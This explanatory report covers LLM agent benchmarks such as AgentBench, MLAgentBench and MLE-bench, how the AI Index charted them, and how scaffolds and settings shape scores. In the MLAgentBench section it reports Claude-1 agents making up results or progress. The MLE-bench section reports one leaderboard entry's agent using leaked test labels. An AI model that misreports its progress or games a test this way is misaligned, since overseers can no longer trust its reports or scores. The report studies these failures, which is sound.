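# LLM agent scores on AgentBench, MLAgentBench and OSWorld, 2023–2026

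## What agent benchmarks measure and which ones the AI Index charted

A large language model works as an agent when it chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action, repeating this until it stops. An agent benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment and a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each task. The environment is the software in which the agent acts, such as a terminal, a database, a game or a desktop.

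AgentBench, MLAgentBench and OSWorld were early agent benchmarks. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of Tsinghua University, Ohio State University and UC Berkeley, tested 27 language models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, databases, a card game and a simulated shopping website. Researchers at Stanford University released MLAgentBench in October 2023. It gives agents machine learning research tasks in which they edit and run code, for example to improve a program that classifies images. A team led by the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld in April 2024. Its agents operate a desktop computer with ordinary applications, files and a web browser.

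AgentBench, MLAgentBench and OSWorld have all appeared in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), but no edition has included all three. How much of a trend the Index shows depends on which benchmarks its editors charted and when.

### Answering and acting

Agent benchmarks test whether a system can finish tasks of many steps in realistic environments, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An agent might have to search a database, apply a policy rule and then update a customer's record in one conversation. In a test such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, a grader compares the model's answers with a key, and nothing the model writes changes what it reads next.

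AgentBench has a small worked example of the loop, which every model sees in its instructions before it starts on the real terminal tasks. The task is to find out how many files are in "/etc", a directory of configuration files on a Linux machine. The agent's first action is a command that lists the directory. The terminal prints a list so long that the program cuts it off, with a note that it has done so. The agent can't count a list it can't see the end of, so its next action is a different command, which feeds the listing into a line counter. The terminal prints 220, and the agent submits 220 as its answer. (Strictly, that command counts subdirectories too, but the example is there to teach the format.)

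The agent in the example switches to the line counter only after seeing that the listing was cut off. It could have started with the counter, since that command doesn't depend on the first result. Either way, it has to run a command and read the output, because the number depends on the machine and a model can't answer from memory.

Liu and colleagues model this setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, (S, A, T, R, U, O). S is the set of possible environment states; in the example, a state is everything on the Linux machine. A is the set of actions, which are shell commands and the submission of an answer. The transition function T: S × A → S gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action. R is the function that assigns the reward, U is the set of task instructions, and O is the set of observations. The process is "partially observable" because the agent receives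 an observation from O instead of the state itself. In the example, it sees only what its commands print, and sometimes only the beginning of that output.

Grading also differs. Some terminal tasks in AgentBench require an answer, as the example does, while others require an operation, such as making files read-only, which leaves no answer to compare with a key. AgentBench grades both kinds with a chain of checking scripts. Script number k receives the agent's answer o₀, if there is one, and the outputs of all earlier scripts, so that oₖ = fₖ(o₀, o₁, …, oₖ₋₁). The agent has solved the task only if every script finishes without an error. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, likewise checks databases, page content and URLs at the end of a run instead of comparing the agent's actions with a reference solution. The agent may therefore take any route that works, and an inefficient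 run scores the same as an efficient one if both succeed.

Agent benchmarks usually report a success rate, the share of tasks or runs that pass the benchmark's test, with no partial credit. AgentBench, however, uses a plain success rate in only three of its eight environments. Its puzzle environment, for instance, measures how much of a hidden story the agent has worked out. An agent can also fail without giving a wrong answer, by writing a command in the wrong format or running out of turns.

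### Model, scaffold and test settings

A language model on its own only produces text. To carry out actions, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that prompts the model, gives it tools, turns its text into commands, runs them and shows it the results.

AgentBench's scaffold prompts the model for a thought and an action in the same turn. Once the conversation exceeds about 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the scaffold drops the oldest rounds, keeps the opening instruction and adds a notice of how many messages are missing. A model that repeats a failed command late in a long task may do so because the first failure is no longer in its input. It might do better with a higher token limit.

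Test settings are the conditions of a run apart from the model and the scaffold, such as the step limit, the token limit and the number of attempts. Liu and colleagues allowed one attempt per task and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero so that others could reproduce the results. In the terminal tasks, they counted a run as a failure if it went over eight rounds.

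AgentBench also kept the prompting simple. The model writes out some reasoning before it acts, without repeated generation, reflection on past mistakes or search over alternative plans, all of which other researchers had already proposed. AgentBench argues that this simple method is the cheapest and most common way to deploy an agent. It is a fair basis for comparing models, but it probably understates what they could have done with a better scaffold.

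An agent benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold and the test settings. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) illustrates this with a chart of results on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. The chart plots one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as two lines, one for each of two scaffolds, against time budget, which is the time limit per run multiplied by the number of attempts. Reporting a single score for that model would require choosing both a scaffold and a time budget.

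Some charts mix models with agent software. The MLAgentBench chart in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* has entries for two models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, each with and without a retrieval component, alongside entries for AutoGPT and LangChain. AutoGPT and LangChain are software for building agents around a model, and the chart's labels omit which model each one used, so the chart is not a ranking of models.

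Question-and-answer tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI warned that companies sometimes use nonstandard prompting, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Its example was Google's MMLU score for Gemini Ultra, which relied on a prompting technique that other developers had not used. Stanford HAI also noted that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported, but it still assumed in its charts that companies' figures were accurate. Agent scores can differ more in this way because the developer chooses the tools, memory and limits as well as the prompt.

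A human baseline, the score of people given the same tasks, is one way to interpret a success rate. It depends on who the people were and how long they had. OSWorld's baseline comes from computer science students, and RE-Bench's comes from more than 60 experts in eight-hour attempts. Stanford HAI's overview chart of AI against human performance shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means that the model scored 5% higher than the people. The 2026 edition of that chart includes OSWorld. No edition has included AgentBench or MLAgentBench, and the Index's separate charts of those two benchmarks show no human baseline.

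The other recurring comparison is between proprietary and open-weight models. A proprietary model is available only through its developer's service. Developers of an open-weight model publish its trained parameters (the weights), so anyone can download, run and modify it. Sources use different terms for the two groups. Liu and colleagues call them "API-based" and "open-sourced"; an API is the interface through which other programs reach the developer's service. Stanford HAI calls proprietary models "closed", and in 2024 it applied that word both to models with limited public access and to models that nobody outside the company could use. "Open source" usually overstates how open the other models are because, as Stanford HAI pointed out in 2025, developers of open-weight models often withhold the code or the training data.

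### What the AI Index charted, 2024 to 2026

The choice of agent benchmarks changed almost completely from one edition to the next.

| Edition | Benchmark | What the chart compares | Where the scores came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AgentBench | ten models | the benchmark's paper |
| 2024 | MLAgentBench | six agents and a baseline, by task | the benchmark's paper |
| 2025 | VisualAgentBench | 15 models | leaderboard |
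| 2025 | RE-Bench | agents and human experts, by time budget | the benchmark's paper |
| 2025 | GAIA | top scores in 2023 and 2024 | leaderboard |
| 2026 | GAIA | scores from January to September 2025 | leaderboard at Princeton University |
| 2026 | OSWorld | scores in 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI, a research group |
| 2026 | WebArena | scores from 2023 to 2026 | leaderboard |
| 2026 | MLE-bench | scores from 2024 to 2026 | leaderboard |
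| 2026 | Cybench | scores from 2024 to 2026 | leaderboard |
| 2026 | τ-bench | seven models | leaderboard |

By 2024, models scored so high on many older tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them, and Stanford HAI added 18 benchmarks new to the AI Index. Two of them, AgentBench and MLAgentBench, covered "agent-based behavior", a new subject for the Index's benchmark tables. In Stanford HAI's article *AI Index* (15 April 2024), Nestor Maslej, the Index's editor-in-chief, described them as tests of how well models can operate semi-autonomously. He took their arrival as a sign that researchers were making agents a priority.

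Both charts reproduce results from the benchmarks' own papers, which the Index team consulted in January 2024. All the scores in the AgentBench chart come from one paper and one round of testing. The chart groups its ten models by release year, 2022 or 2023, which makes it easy to misread as a time series.

A year later, the agents section no longer included AgentBench or MLAgentBench. Stanford HAI instead covered RE-Bench; VisualAgentBench, whose agents work from images as well as text; and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing and other tools. It opened the section by saying that few agent benchmarks had been widely adopted, and that AgentBench and MLAgentBench had not been. AgentBench appears elsewhere in the 2025 edition only on a chart that rates benchmarks for their design and usability, with no new model scores.

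Stanford HAI attributed the low adoption partly to the tasks, which are "more diverse, dynamic, and variable" than classifying images or answering questions about language. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI describes benchmarks for tool-using agents and other interactive systems as underdeveloped. One reason it gives is that such tasks can be done in several valid ways, which makes repeatable scoring hard. Even in the file-counting example, several different commands would have produced the number.

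This explanation is reasonable but can't be complete, because OSWorld and GAIA are also varied and dynamic, and both have a chart with a time axis. It also seems to have mattered that someone kept collecting scores for them in a place the Index team checked. Liu and colleagues set up a public leaderboard for AgentBench too, but the Index took its AgentBench figures from the paper.

The 2026 edition charted the most agent benchmarks. Besides GAIA and OSWorld, Stanford HAI included WebArena, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and τ-bench (customer service with rules to follow). Neither AgentBench nor MLAgentBench reappeared. MLE-bench covers a similar subject to MLAgentBench, but its tasks and scoring are different, so a trend line joining their scores would be meaningless.

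The Index therefore gives only one snapshot each of AgentBench and MLAgentBench. Agents appear to improve across the three editions from 2024 to 2026, but the tests changed along with the models. GAIA is the only benchmark in the agents sections of two editions, and its 2026 chart starts, in January 2025, far below where its 2025 chart ended. The best agents are very unlikely to have become that much worse over the new year. The most likely explanation is that the agents on the Princeton leaderboard, which the later chart uses, ran with different scaffolds and settings.

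## AgentBench: eight environments and the early lead of proprietary models

Three of AgentBench's eight environments require code or queries. The operating system environment is the Linux terminal from the file-counting example. In the database environment, the agent writes queries in SQL, the standard database language, to answer questions about tables or change them. In the knowledge graph environment, it looks up facts in Freebase, which links more than 45 million people, places and things, to answer questions such as which musical instruments Minnesota-born Nobel Prize winners play.

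Three more environments are games. In the card game, the agent commands four fish against a team run by a fixed algorithm. In the lateral thinking puzzles, it gets the end of a strange story and must work out the rest by questioning a host, who can answer only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of rooms and objects, and have goals such as putting a pan on the dining table.

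The last two environments use web pages. In web shopping, taken from the earlier benchmark WebShop, the agent searches a simulated store for a suitable product. In web browsing, taken from Mind2Web, it clicks, selects and types on many kinds of website, and its score is the share of individual steps it gets right.

Liu and colleagues gave every model the same simple prompt and one attempt per task, and did not train any of them on the environments. The test set has 1,014 tasks, including 300 for databases but only 50 household tasks, 50 puzzles and 20 card games. GPT-4's 78% success rate on household tasks therefore means it completed 39 of 50.

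### How the overall score works

The environments differ greatly in difficulty. The tested models averaged 30.7 in web shopping and 3.5 on the puzzles, so a plain average would depend far more on shopping. To get the overall score, Liu and colleagues instead divided a model's score in each environment by the tested models' average there, then averaged the eight results. A model that matches the average in every environment scores 1.

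The table shows this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4 and for CodeLlama-34B, a 34-billion-parameter programming model from Meta that was the best open-weight model in the test. The last column shows the result for a hypothetical model that scores 100 in every environment.

| Environment | Average of models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 ÷ average | CodeLlama-34B | CodeLlama-34B ÷ average | 100 ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
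| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 2.8 | 0.26 | 9.26 |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 14.0 | 1.08 | 7.69 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 23.5 | 1.69 | 7.19 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 8.4 | 0.70 | 8.33 |
| Puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 28.57 |
| Household | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 4.0 | 0.31 | 7.69 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 52.1 | 1.70 | 3.26 |
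| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 20.0 | 1.72 | 8.62 |
| **Overall score** | | | **4.01** | | **0.96** | **10.08** |

A perfect score is therefore about 10.1, and GPT-4 reached 40% of it. The puzzles account for more than a third of that maximum. One extra point on the puzzles raises the overall score almost nine times as much as one extra point in web shopping, so GPT-4's 16.6 on the puzzles adds more than twice as much to its overall score as its 61.1 in web shopping.

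The averages also depend on which models were in the pool, so a different pool would have given GPT-4 a different score for the same behavior. Liu and colleagues computed the averages from 27 models and fixed them for future use. Nineteen of those models were open-weight, and most of these did badly, which lowered the averages and raised every strong model's score.

The August 2023 preprint gave GPT-4 an overall AgentBench score of 4.41, and the conference version published in 2024 gave it 4.01. Liu and colleagues adjusted some task settings and added models in version 0.2 of the benchmark, and either change could have moved the score. Plotting both scores on one chart would make GPT-4 appear to get worse, which is one reason not to mix versions.

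### The first results

The ten proprietary models in the conference version averaged 2.32 and the 19 open-weight models averaged 0.51. The two groups didn't overlap. The weakest proprietary model, OpenAI's older text-davinci-002, scored 1.25, well above CodeLlama-34B. GPT-4 had the best score in six of the eight environments.

Liu and colleagues added two of the proprietary models after setting the averages. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 3.11, and GLM-4, from Tsinghua and Zhipu AI, scored 2.89. Both came out in 2024, and both scored below the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

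That order is not reliable, because a later run changed it. *ChatGLM* (2024), the technical report on the GLM-4 models, gives results for seven of the eight environments, using the original averages as divisors. It omits the card game, which took too long to run. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.62 in this second run, about 0.6 higher than the 3.03 calculated from the conference paper's results for the same seven environments. Its knowledge graph score alone rose from 34.6 to 53.4. In the *ChatGLM* comparison, GPT-4 scored 3.69, a newer version of GPT-4 scored 3.77, and a newer version of GLM-4 came first with 3.79. Zhipu AI, which develops GLM-4, also paid the computing costs of the original AgentBench study. The *ChatGLM* comparison includes no open-weight model, so it provides no evidence about the gap between proprietary and open-weight models.

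Liu and colleagues also recorded how runs ended. The most common failure was running out of rounds or repeatedly giving the same output, which happened in 82.5% of puzzle runs and 67.9% of knowledge graph runs. They took this as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. The model broke the required output format in 53.3% of database runs and 38.5% of card games, and chose an action that the environment didn't offer in 64.1% of household runs.

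These shares are averages over all models, so they mostly reflect the weak ones. A run could also end normally and still fail. In the terminal, 75% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate was about 11%, so most of the failures there were wrong answers or operations that didn't work.

Size alone explains little of the difference in scores among open-weight models. Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose model, scored 0.78 with 70 billion parameters and 0.77 with 13 billion. Vicuna-13B, which has the same 13-billion-parameter base but was trained on ChatGPT conversations shared by users, scored 0.93. Liu and colleagues concluded that good training data for following instructions mattered a great deal.

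### The 317.7% lead in the 2024 AI Index

Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index compared closed and open models on ten benchmarks, including AgentBench. The best closed model led the best open one by a median of 24.2%. On AgentBench, the best closed model scored 4.01 and the best open one 0.96, a lead of 317.7%.

The scoring rule accounts for part of that figure. With a plain average over the eight environments, GPT-4 scores 49.1 and CodeLlama-34B scores 15.7, which reduces the lead to about 213%. The overall score widens the gap because it gives the most weight to environments where the average model scored close to zero, which are also where GPT-4 was furthest ahead. In web shopping, GPT-4 led CodeLlama-34B by only 17%.

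A relative lead can also be much larger when the lower score is small. If the best open model scores 70% on a test, even a perfect closed model would lead by only 43%, so a lead near 213% would be impossible. The difference between 24.2% and 317.7% is therefore a poor measure of how much harder acting is than answering questions for open-weight models.

The figure also compares GPT-4 only with open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, because Liu and colleagues had limited computing resources. They said that these included nearly all the good open-weight models at the time, which is probably right, and the Llama 2 results suggest that a bigger model wouldn't automatically have done better. Even after all these corrections, GPT-4 scored more than three times as high on the plain average, a difference too large to be noise.

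### Training open-weight models on the same environments

Two months after the preprint, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), an overlapping group at Tsinghua, tried to close the gap with proprietary models through training. For *AgentTuning*, they had models, mostly GPT-4, attempt tasks in six of AgentBench's eight environments. They kept 1,866 runs, nearly all complete successes, and trained Llama 2 to imitate them, mixing in ordinary conversations. The resulting models are called AgentLM.

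Zeng and colleagues then tested the models on new tasks in the six training environments and on six other agent tests, including AgentBench's card game and WebArena. They used AgentBench's scoring method with newly computed averages, so these scores are on a different scale from the 4.01 and 0.96 above.

| Model | Six training environments | Six other agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.27 | 0.51 |
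| AgentLM-70B | 2.55 | 1.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 2.75 | 2.13 |

GPT-4 led AgentLM-70B by only 8% in the environments used to train AgentLM-70B, but by 52% on the other tests. The second figure is the better guide to general ability. AgentLM-70B was still a large improvement over Llama 2 without that training, since GPT-4 had scored about four times as high as that model on the same tests.

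Much of the gain came from removing elementary mistakes. In one knowledge graph task, the original Llama 2 made a faulty function call, refused to fix it and output instructions for the user to implement the function. AgentLM wrote the correct call. Zeng and colleagues argued that Llama 2 already had the ability and that training had activated it without overfitting to the tasks.

Later evidence counts partly against this. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the names of the actions in AgentBench but kept the tasks, the behavior of the environments and the detailed description of each action the same. A model that uses the descriptions should score about the same after the change. In web shopping, AgentLM-13B fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms, and to 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols. AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2 on database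 tasks with synonyms. GPT-3.5, which was only prompted, scored slightly higher in web shopping after the change.

The pattern has exceptions. When symbols replaced the command names, AgentLM-70B lost only about 10 points on household tasks, and GPT-5-mini, a proprietary model, dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 in web shopping. But in at least two environments, much of AgentLM's score seems to have depended on familiar names.

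### The function-calling version and AgentRL

The AgentBench team later made a function-calling version, in which the model gives a function name and arguments in a structured call instead of writing a command as free text. This should prevent many of the format errors that spoiled the database runs in 2023. The new version keeps five environments (household, database, knowledge graph, operating system and web shopping), and its overall score is a simple average of success rates.

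The fullest set of results comes from *AgentRL* (2025), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). They trained open-weight models on all five environments by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the choices that led to success. They compared these models with proprietary and open-weight models that they prompted but did not train.

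| Model | Weights | Trained by AgentRL on the five environments | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | open | yes | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | open | yes | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | proprietary | no | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | no | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | no | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | open | no | 37.2% |

A model with 3 billion parameters thus ranks above Claude and GPT-5. AgentRL models also take the first five places in an April 2026 copy of the public leaderboard, which combines Liu and colleagues' function-calling results with those from *AgentRL*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is sixth with 58.9%.

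The ranking is unfair as a comparison of general ability. Training raised Qwen2.5-32B by 33 points on the five environments, but by only 1.5 points on a separate function-calling test, BFCL-v3. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on one environment each. The version trained on databases solved 0.2% of household tasks, down from 8.7% before training. The ranking does fairly support a narrower claim. In these environments, someone who knew the job in advance could clearly train a small open-weight model to do it better than a prompted proprietary one.

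The results also include AgentLM-70B at 51.4%, just below GPT-5, but that row is not comparable with those of the newly tested models. It repeats the 2023 figures from a different version of the tasks, and its web shopping figure is a reward that gives partial credit, whereas theirs are success rates.

The models that only received prompts are a better basis for judging the gap. Among them, Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking led DeepSeek-R1 by 18%. On the same five environments in 2023, plain averages were 54.5 for GPT-4 and 19.3 for CodeLlama-34B, a lead of about 182%. The drop is so large that the gap almost certainly narrowed. It is harder to say how much of this is due to better open-weight models, because the command format and the shopping measure changed, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times the limit of the first study.

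Scores from different set-ups are not comparable. GPT-4 completed 78% of household tasks in 2023, while GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, completed 28.3% in the function-calling version. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 48.0% for GPT-4o on ALFWorld, the source of those tasks, under a third set-up. It also compares prompted proprietary models with small open-weight models trained for the tasks. No AgentBench series has tested successive proprietary and open-weight models on the same tasks with the same scaffold and settings.

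### The gap on other tests

Open-weight models stayed far behind for longer on visual tasks. *VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on household simulation, Minecraft, Android phones, websites and the repair of web page layouts. GPT-4o succeeded in 36.2% of tasks with prompting alone. The open-weight models could rarely follow the instructions and scored 0% in early trials, so the team trained them on 4,482 example runs from the same five environments. The best of them, InternVL-2, then reached 16.0%, less than half of GPT-4o's score despite the extra training. All the open-weight models were small, however, and the team expected larger ones to do better.

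The 2025 AI Index gave a much more optimistic picture of the general gap between open and closed models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, Stanford HAI found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. These votes mostly reflect the quality of conversation, and an agent that writes pleasant answers can still repeat itself in a terminal until it runs out of rounds. The 1.70% gap therefore doesn't imply a similar gap in finished tasks.

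Results from late 2026 differ on how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a score of 82.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59.9 for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on computer security work using a common scaffold, and found the leading open-weight and proprietary models indistinguishable at the standard turn limit. Open-weight models scored highest when the limit was relaxed, because it had been cutting some models off before they finished. Some models whose 2023 runs ended at a turn limit may also have needed more turns, although those that were merely repeating themselves would have gained nothing.

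## MLAgentBench: machine learning experiments run by agents

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), the first version of MLAgentBench, gave agents a routine part of a machine learning researcher's job, which is to change a program, train a model with it, look at the result and decide what to change next. MLAgentBench allows up to 50 actions, compared with eight rounds for a terminal task in AgentBench, and a single action can be a full training run.

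### Improving an image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The agent starts with the data and a 106-line script, train.py, which trains a small neural network to classify the photographs. It must improve the network's performance by more than 10%, using at most ten epochs (passes through the training data), and save the predictions for the test images in a file. Each task in the *MLAgentBench* code repository has a folder the agent can see and a hidden folder with the grading script.

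The agent can list, read, copy and edit files, undo an edit, run any Python script and submit a final answer. To make a large edit, it describes the change in words, and a separate call to a language model rewrites the file. Before each action, the scaffold makes the model write a reflection on the last result, an updated research plan and a "fact check" that separates confirmed results from guesses.

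Huang and colleagues describe in detail one run of an agent using Anthropic's Claude-1. The agent read train.py, ran it unchanged to get a baseline and then tried three changes.

| Change to train.py | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None (starter code) | 52.53% |
| Learning rate raised from 0.1 to 0.3 | 9.99% |
| Dropout added | 49.34% |
| More filters in the image layers | 64.31% |

The agent tripled the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the network's parameters, and the network then did no better than guessing among ten classes. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also made the result worse. Adding filters, which detect patterns in an image, improved the result, and the agent submitted the predictions from that version.

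A run succeeds if its final result beats the starter code's average performance by more than 10%. From 52.53%, that requires about 57.8%, so this run passed easily and would have passed even if the rule had meant ten percentage points. The starter script prints accuracy on the test images, so the agent chose its version using the same images that determined its grade. This hardly matters for a 12-point gain after three changes, but it would inflate the score of an agent that tried hundreds.

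However, Claude-1 often failed on this task. In 40% of all its runs the agent got stuck debugging its own edits, and in 20% it made up results or progress. One agent reported that an accuracy of 26.35% improved on the baseline by 10%, although its notes recorded a baseline of 51.80%. GPT-4 mostly avoided both problems and failed more often because of a bad plan.

### The 2023 and 2024 versions

The October 2023 version, which the 2024 AI Index charted, had 15 tasks. They included well-known datasets, machine learning contests on the website Kaggle, current research problems, speeding up slow code and writing research tools. GPT-4 did best on almost all of them, even though Huang and colleagues limited it to 30 actions to save money and allowed 50 for Claude-1. They ran GPT-4 only eight times per task, so a single run changes its success rate on a task by 12.5 percentage points.

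AutoGPT and LangChain both ran on Claude-1, though the AI Index chart doesn't identify their models. Huang and colleagues' own scaffold did much better than both with the same model on five tasks, including CIFAR-10. It had a memory file called the research log, which helped on complex tasks but hurt on simple ones. On CIFAR-10, Claude-1 without the log could beat GPT-4 with it.

The conference version of *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) had 13 tasks. It most likely dropped the two tool-writing tasks, which had no numerical score and which no agent had completed. It compared seven models, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest average success rate, at 37.5%. The comparison included GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so Claude 3 Opus beat the previous leader on the same tasks.

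Mistral AI's Mixtral was the only open-weight model of the seven. It scored below Claude 3 Opus, but one model's score isn't enough to measure how far behind open-weight models were as a group. On AgentBench, the best open-weight model scored nearly twice the open-weight average, so testing only one of them could have made the gap look much larger or smaller.

### Old datasets and new problems

The averages combine very different success rates across tasks. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 succeeded almost 90% of the time on ogbn-arxiv, a widely used dataset of scientific papers that a model must sort by subject. It succeeded in 0–30% of runs on recent Kaggle challenges and BabyLM, a task that requires training a language model on only about 10 million words. It never succeeded at BabyLM. In the 2024 results, success rates ranged from 100% on older datasets to 0% on some Kaggle challenges that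 may have appeared after the models were trained.

Memorization could produce this pattern. A model's training data probably includes many solutions to CIFAR-10, but none to a contest that opened after training. But the tasks also differ in difficulty. Researchers had not agreed on the best approach to BabyLM, whereas standard networks classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the starter code leaves a lot of room for improvement. The example run also didn't need a memorized solution, because adding filters is general advice that works on many image problems.

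*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested memorization more directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 75 past Kaggle competitions, both with their original descriptions and with descriptions rewritten to hide where each competition came from. It won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. It also did no better on competitions whose web pages and discussions were more familiar to its base model, as measured by the probability the model assigned to their text. GPT-4o therefore probably did not win its medals by recalling whole solutions, although it may have reused general strategies. Task difficulty probably explains at least as much of the spread in MLAgentBench scores as memorization does.

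MLAgentBench scores end in 2024, and apparently no runs of models from 2025 or 2026 have been published. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the repository in March 2025, the last code change was dated 19 June 2024. Other researchers kept using the benchmark's agent scaffold, under the name MLAB, on newer tests.

### MLE-bench: competing for Kaggle medals

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is more demanding. The agent gets a competition's description and data but no starter code, and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. A grader compares the result with the original human leaderboard, and the attempt succeeds if it would have won at least a bronze medal. A bronze requires finishing in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams took part, and in the top 10% when there were 1,000 or more. The agent can check its file's format but doesn't see its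 test score.

The best agent at release, OpenAI's o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 16.9% of attempts, and in 34.1% of competitions when it had eight attempts at each. The 2026 AI Index charted a top rate of 64.4%, and several later results are higher. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an average of 70.2% over three 24-hour runs. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 for an agent that keeps a list of suspected obstacles and runs experiments to test them.

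Chen and colleagues call their 76.0% medal rate, from November 2026, the highest on the full benchmark, but *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reported a higher one in August. Its system won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions, or 80.0%. The system runs several agents in parallel and uses their findings to plan the next round. The paper reports one final result per competition, so each medal changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

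The gap between proprietary and open-weight models also narrowed on this test. In 2024, with the AIDE scaffold, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B won medals in 3.0% of competitions, and o1-preview's rate was more than five times as high. In December 2025, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reached 56.4% with one scaffold, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 59.6% with another. Li and colleagues got the highest score, 80.0%, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is probably open-weight because DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 73.3% and cost about twelve times as much. The scaffolds differed in both later comparisons, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the models alone.

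Faults in *MLE-bench* may have raised some scores. The top entry in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard in OpenAI's repository has 77.8%, but its developers reported that their agent used leaked test labels. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files reveal answers, but these can add at most 5.3 points to a medal rate, so they can't explain the rise since 2024.

Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026), which compares agents on 17 of the tasks, cites a competition in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In the paper's comparison, AIDE won gold twice as often as a method called Fusion, but Fusion's average position among the human entrants was 10.4 percentile points higher.

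### How much the scaffold changes the score

MLE-bench gives the clearest measurements of the scaffold's effect, because researchers have run the same model on the same 75 competitions with different scaffolds. All the runs below had a 24-hour limit. The first four results come from Chan and colleagues, and the others from OpenAI's leaderboard.

| Model | Scaffold | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MLAB, from MLAgentBench | 0.8% |
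| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 8.7% |
| o1-preview | AIDE | 16.9% |
| o1-preview | R&D-Agent | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent 2.0 | 59.6% |

GPT-4o won medals about 11 times as often with AIDE as with MLAB. The exact ratio is unreliable, because MLAB's 0.8% medal rate is only about two medals in 225 runs, and OpenAI's leaderboard lists the rate as 1.6%. Even so, changing the scaffold mattered about as much as changing the model did in the original experiments.

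Chan and colleagues found that much of the difference arose because agents using MLAB and OpenHands often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions were to keep improving their solutions for the full 24 hours. AIDE, built for Kaggle competitions, kept prompting the model for a better solution. MLAB also let the model open files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window. Extra hardware made little difference, as GPT-4o with AIDE scored 9.1% without a graphics processor and 10.2% with two.

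The two Famou-Agent results use the same model and are less than three months apart, but the second is 16 points higher. A chart of the best MLE-bench score over time therefore reflects progress in both scaffolds and models, without showing how much each contributed.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* reports that a better combination of search strategy and editing operations raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, from 39.6% to 47.7%. On the same benchmark, *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports a rise from 40.9% to 77.3% for an agent that stores skills from earlier work and reuses them. The lower figure comes from a single pass and the higher one from a campaign with several phases, so extra attempts may explain some of that gain.

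### RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench

RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven AI research problems at equal time budgets. METR, the nonprofit that developed it, found that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helps explain their early lead, but they gained less from additional time. The agents tested were from 2024, and newer ones may well stay ahead for longer.

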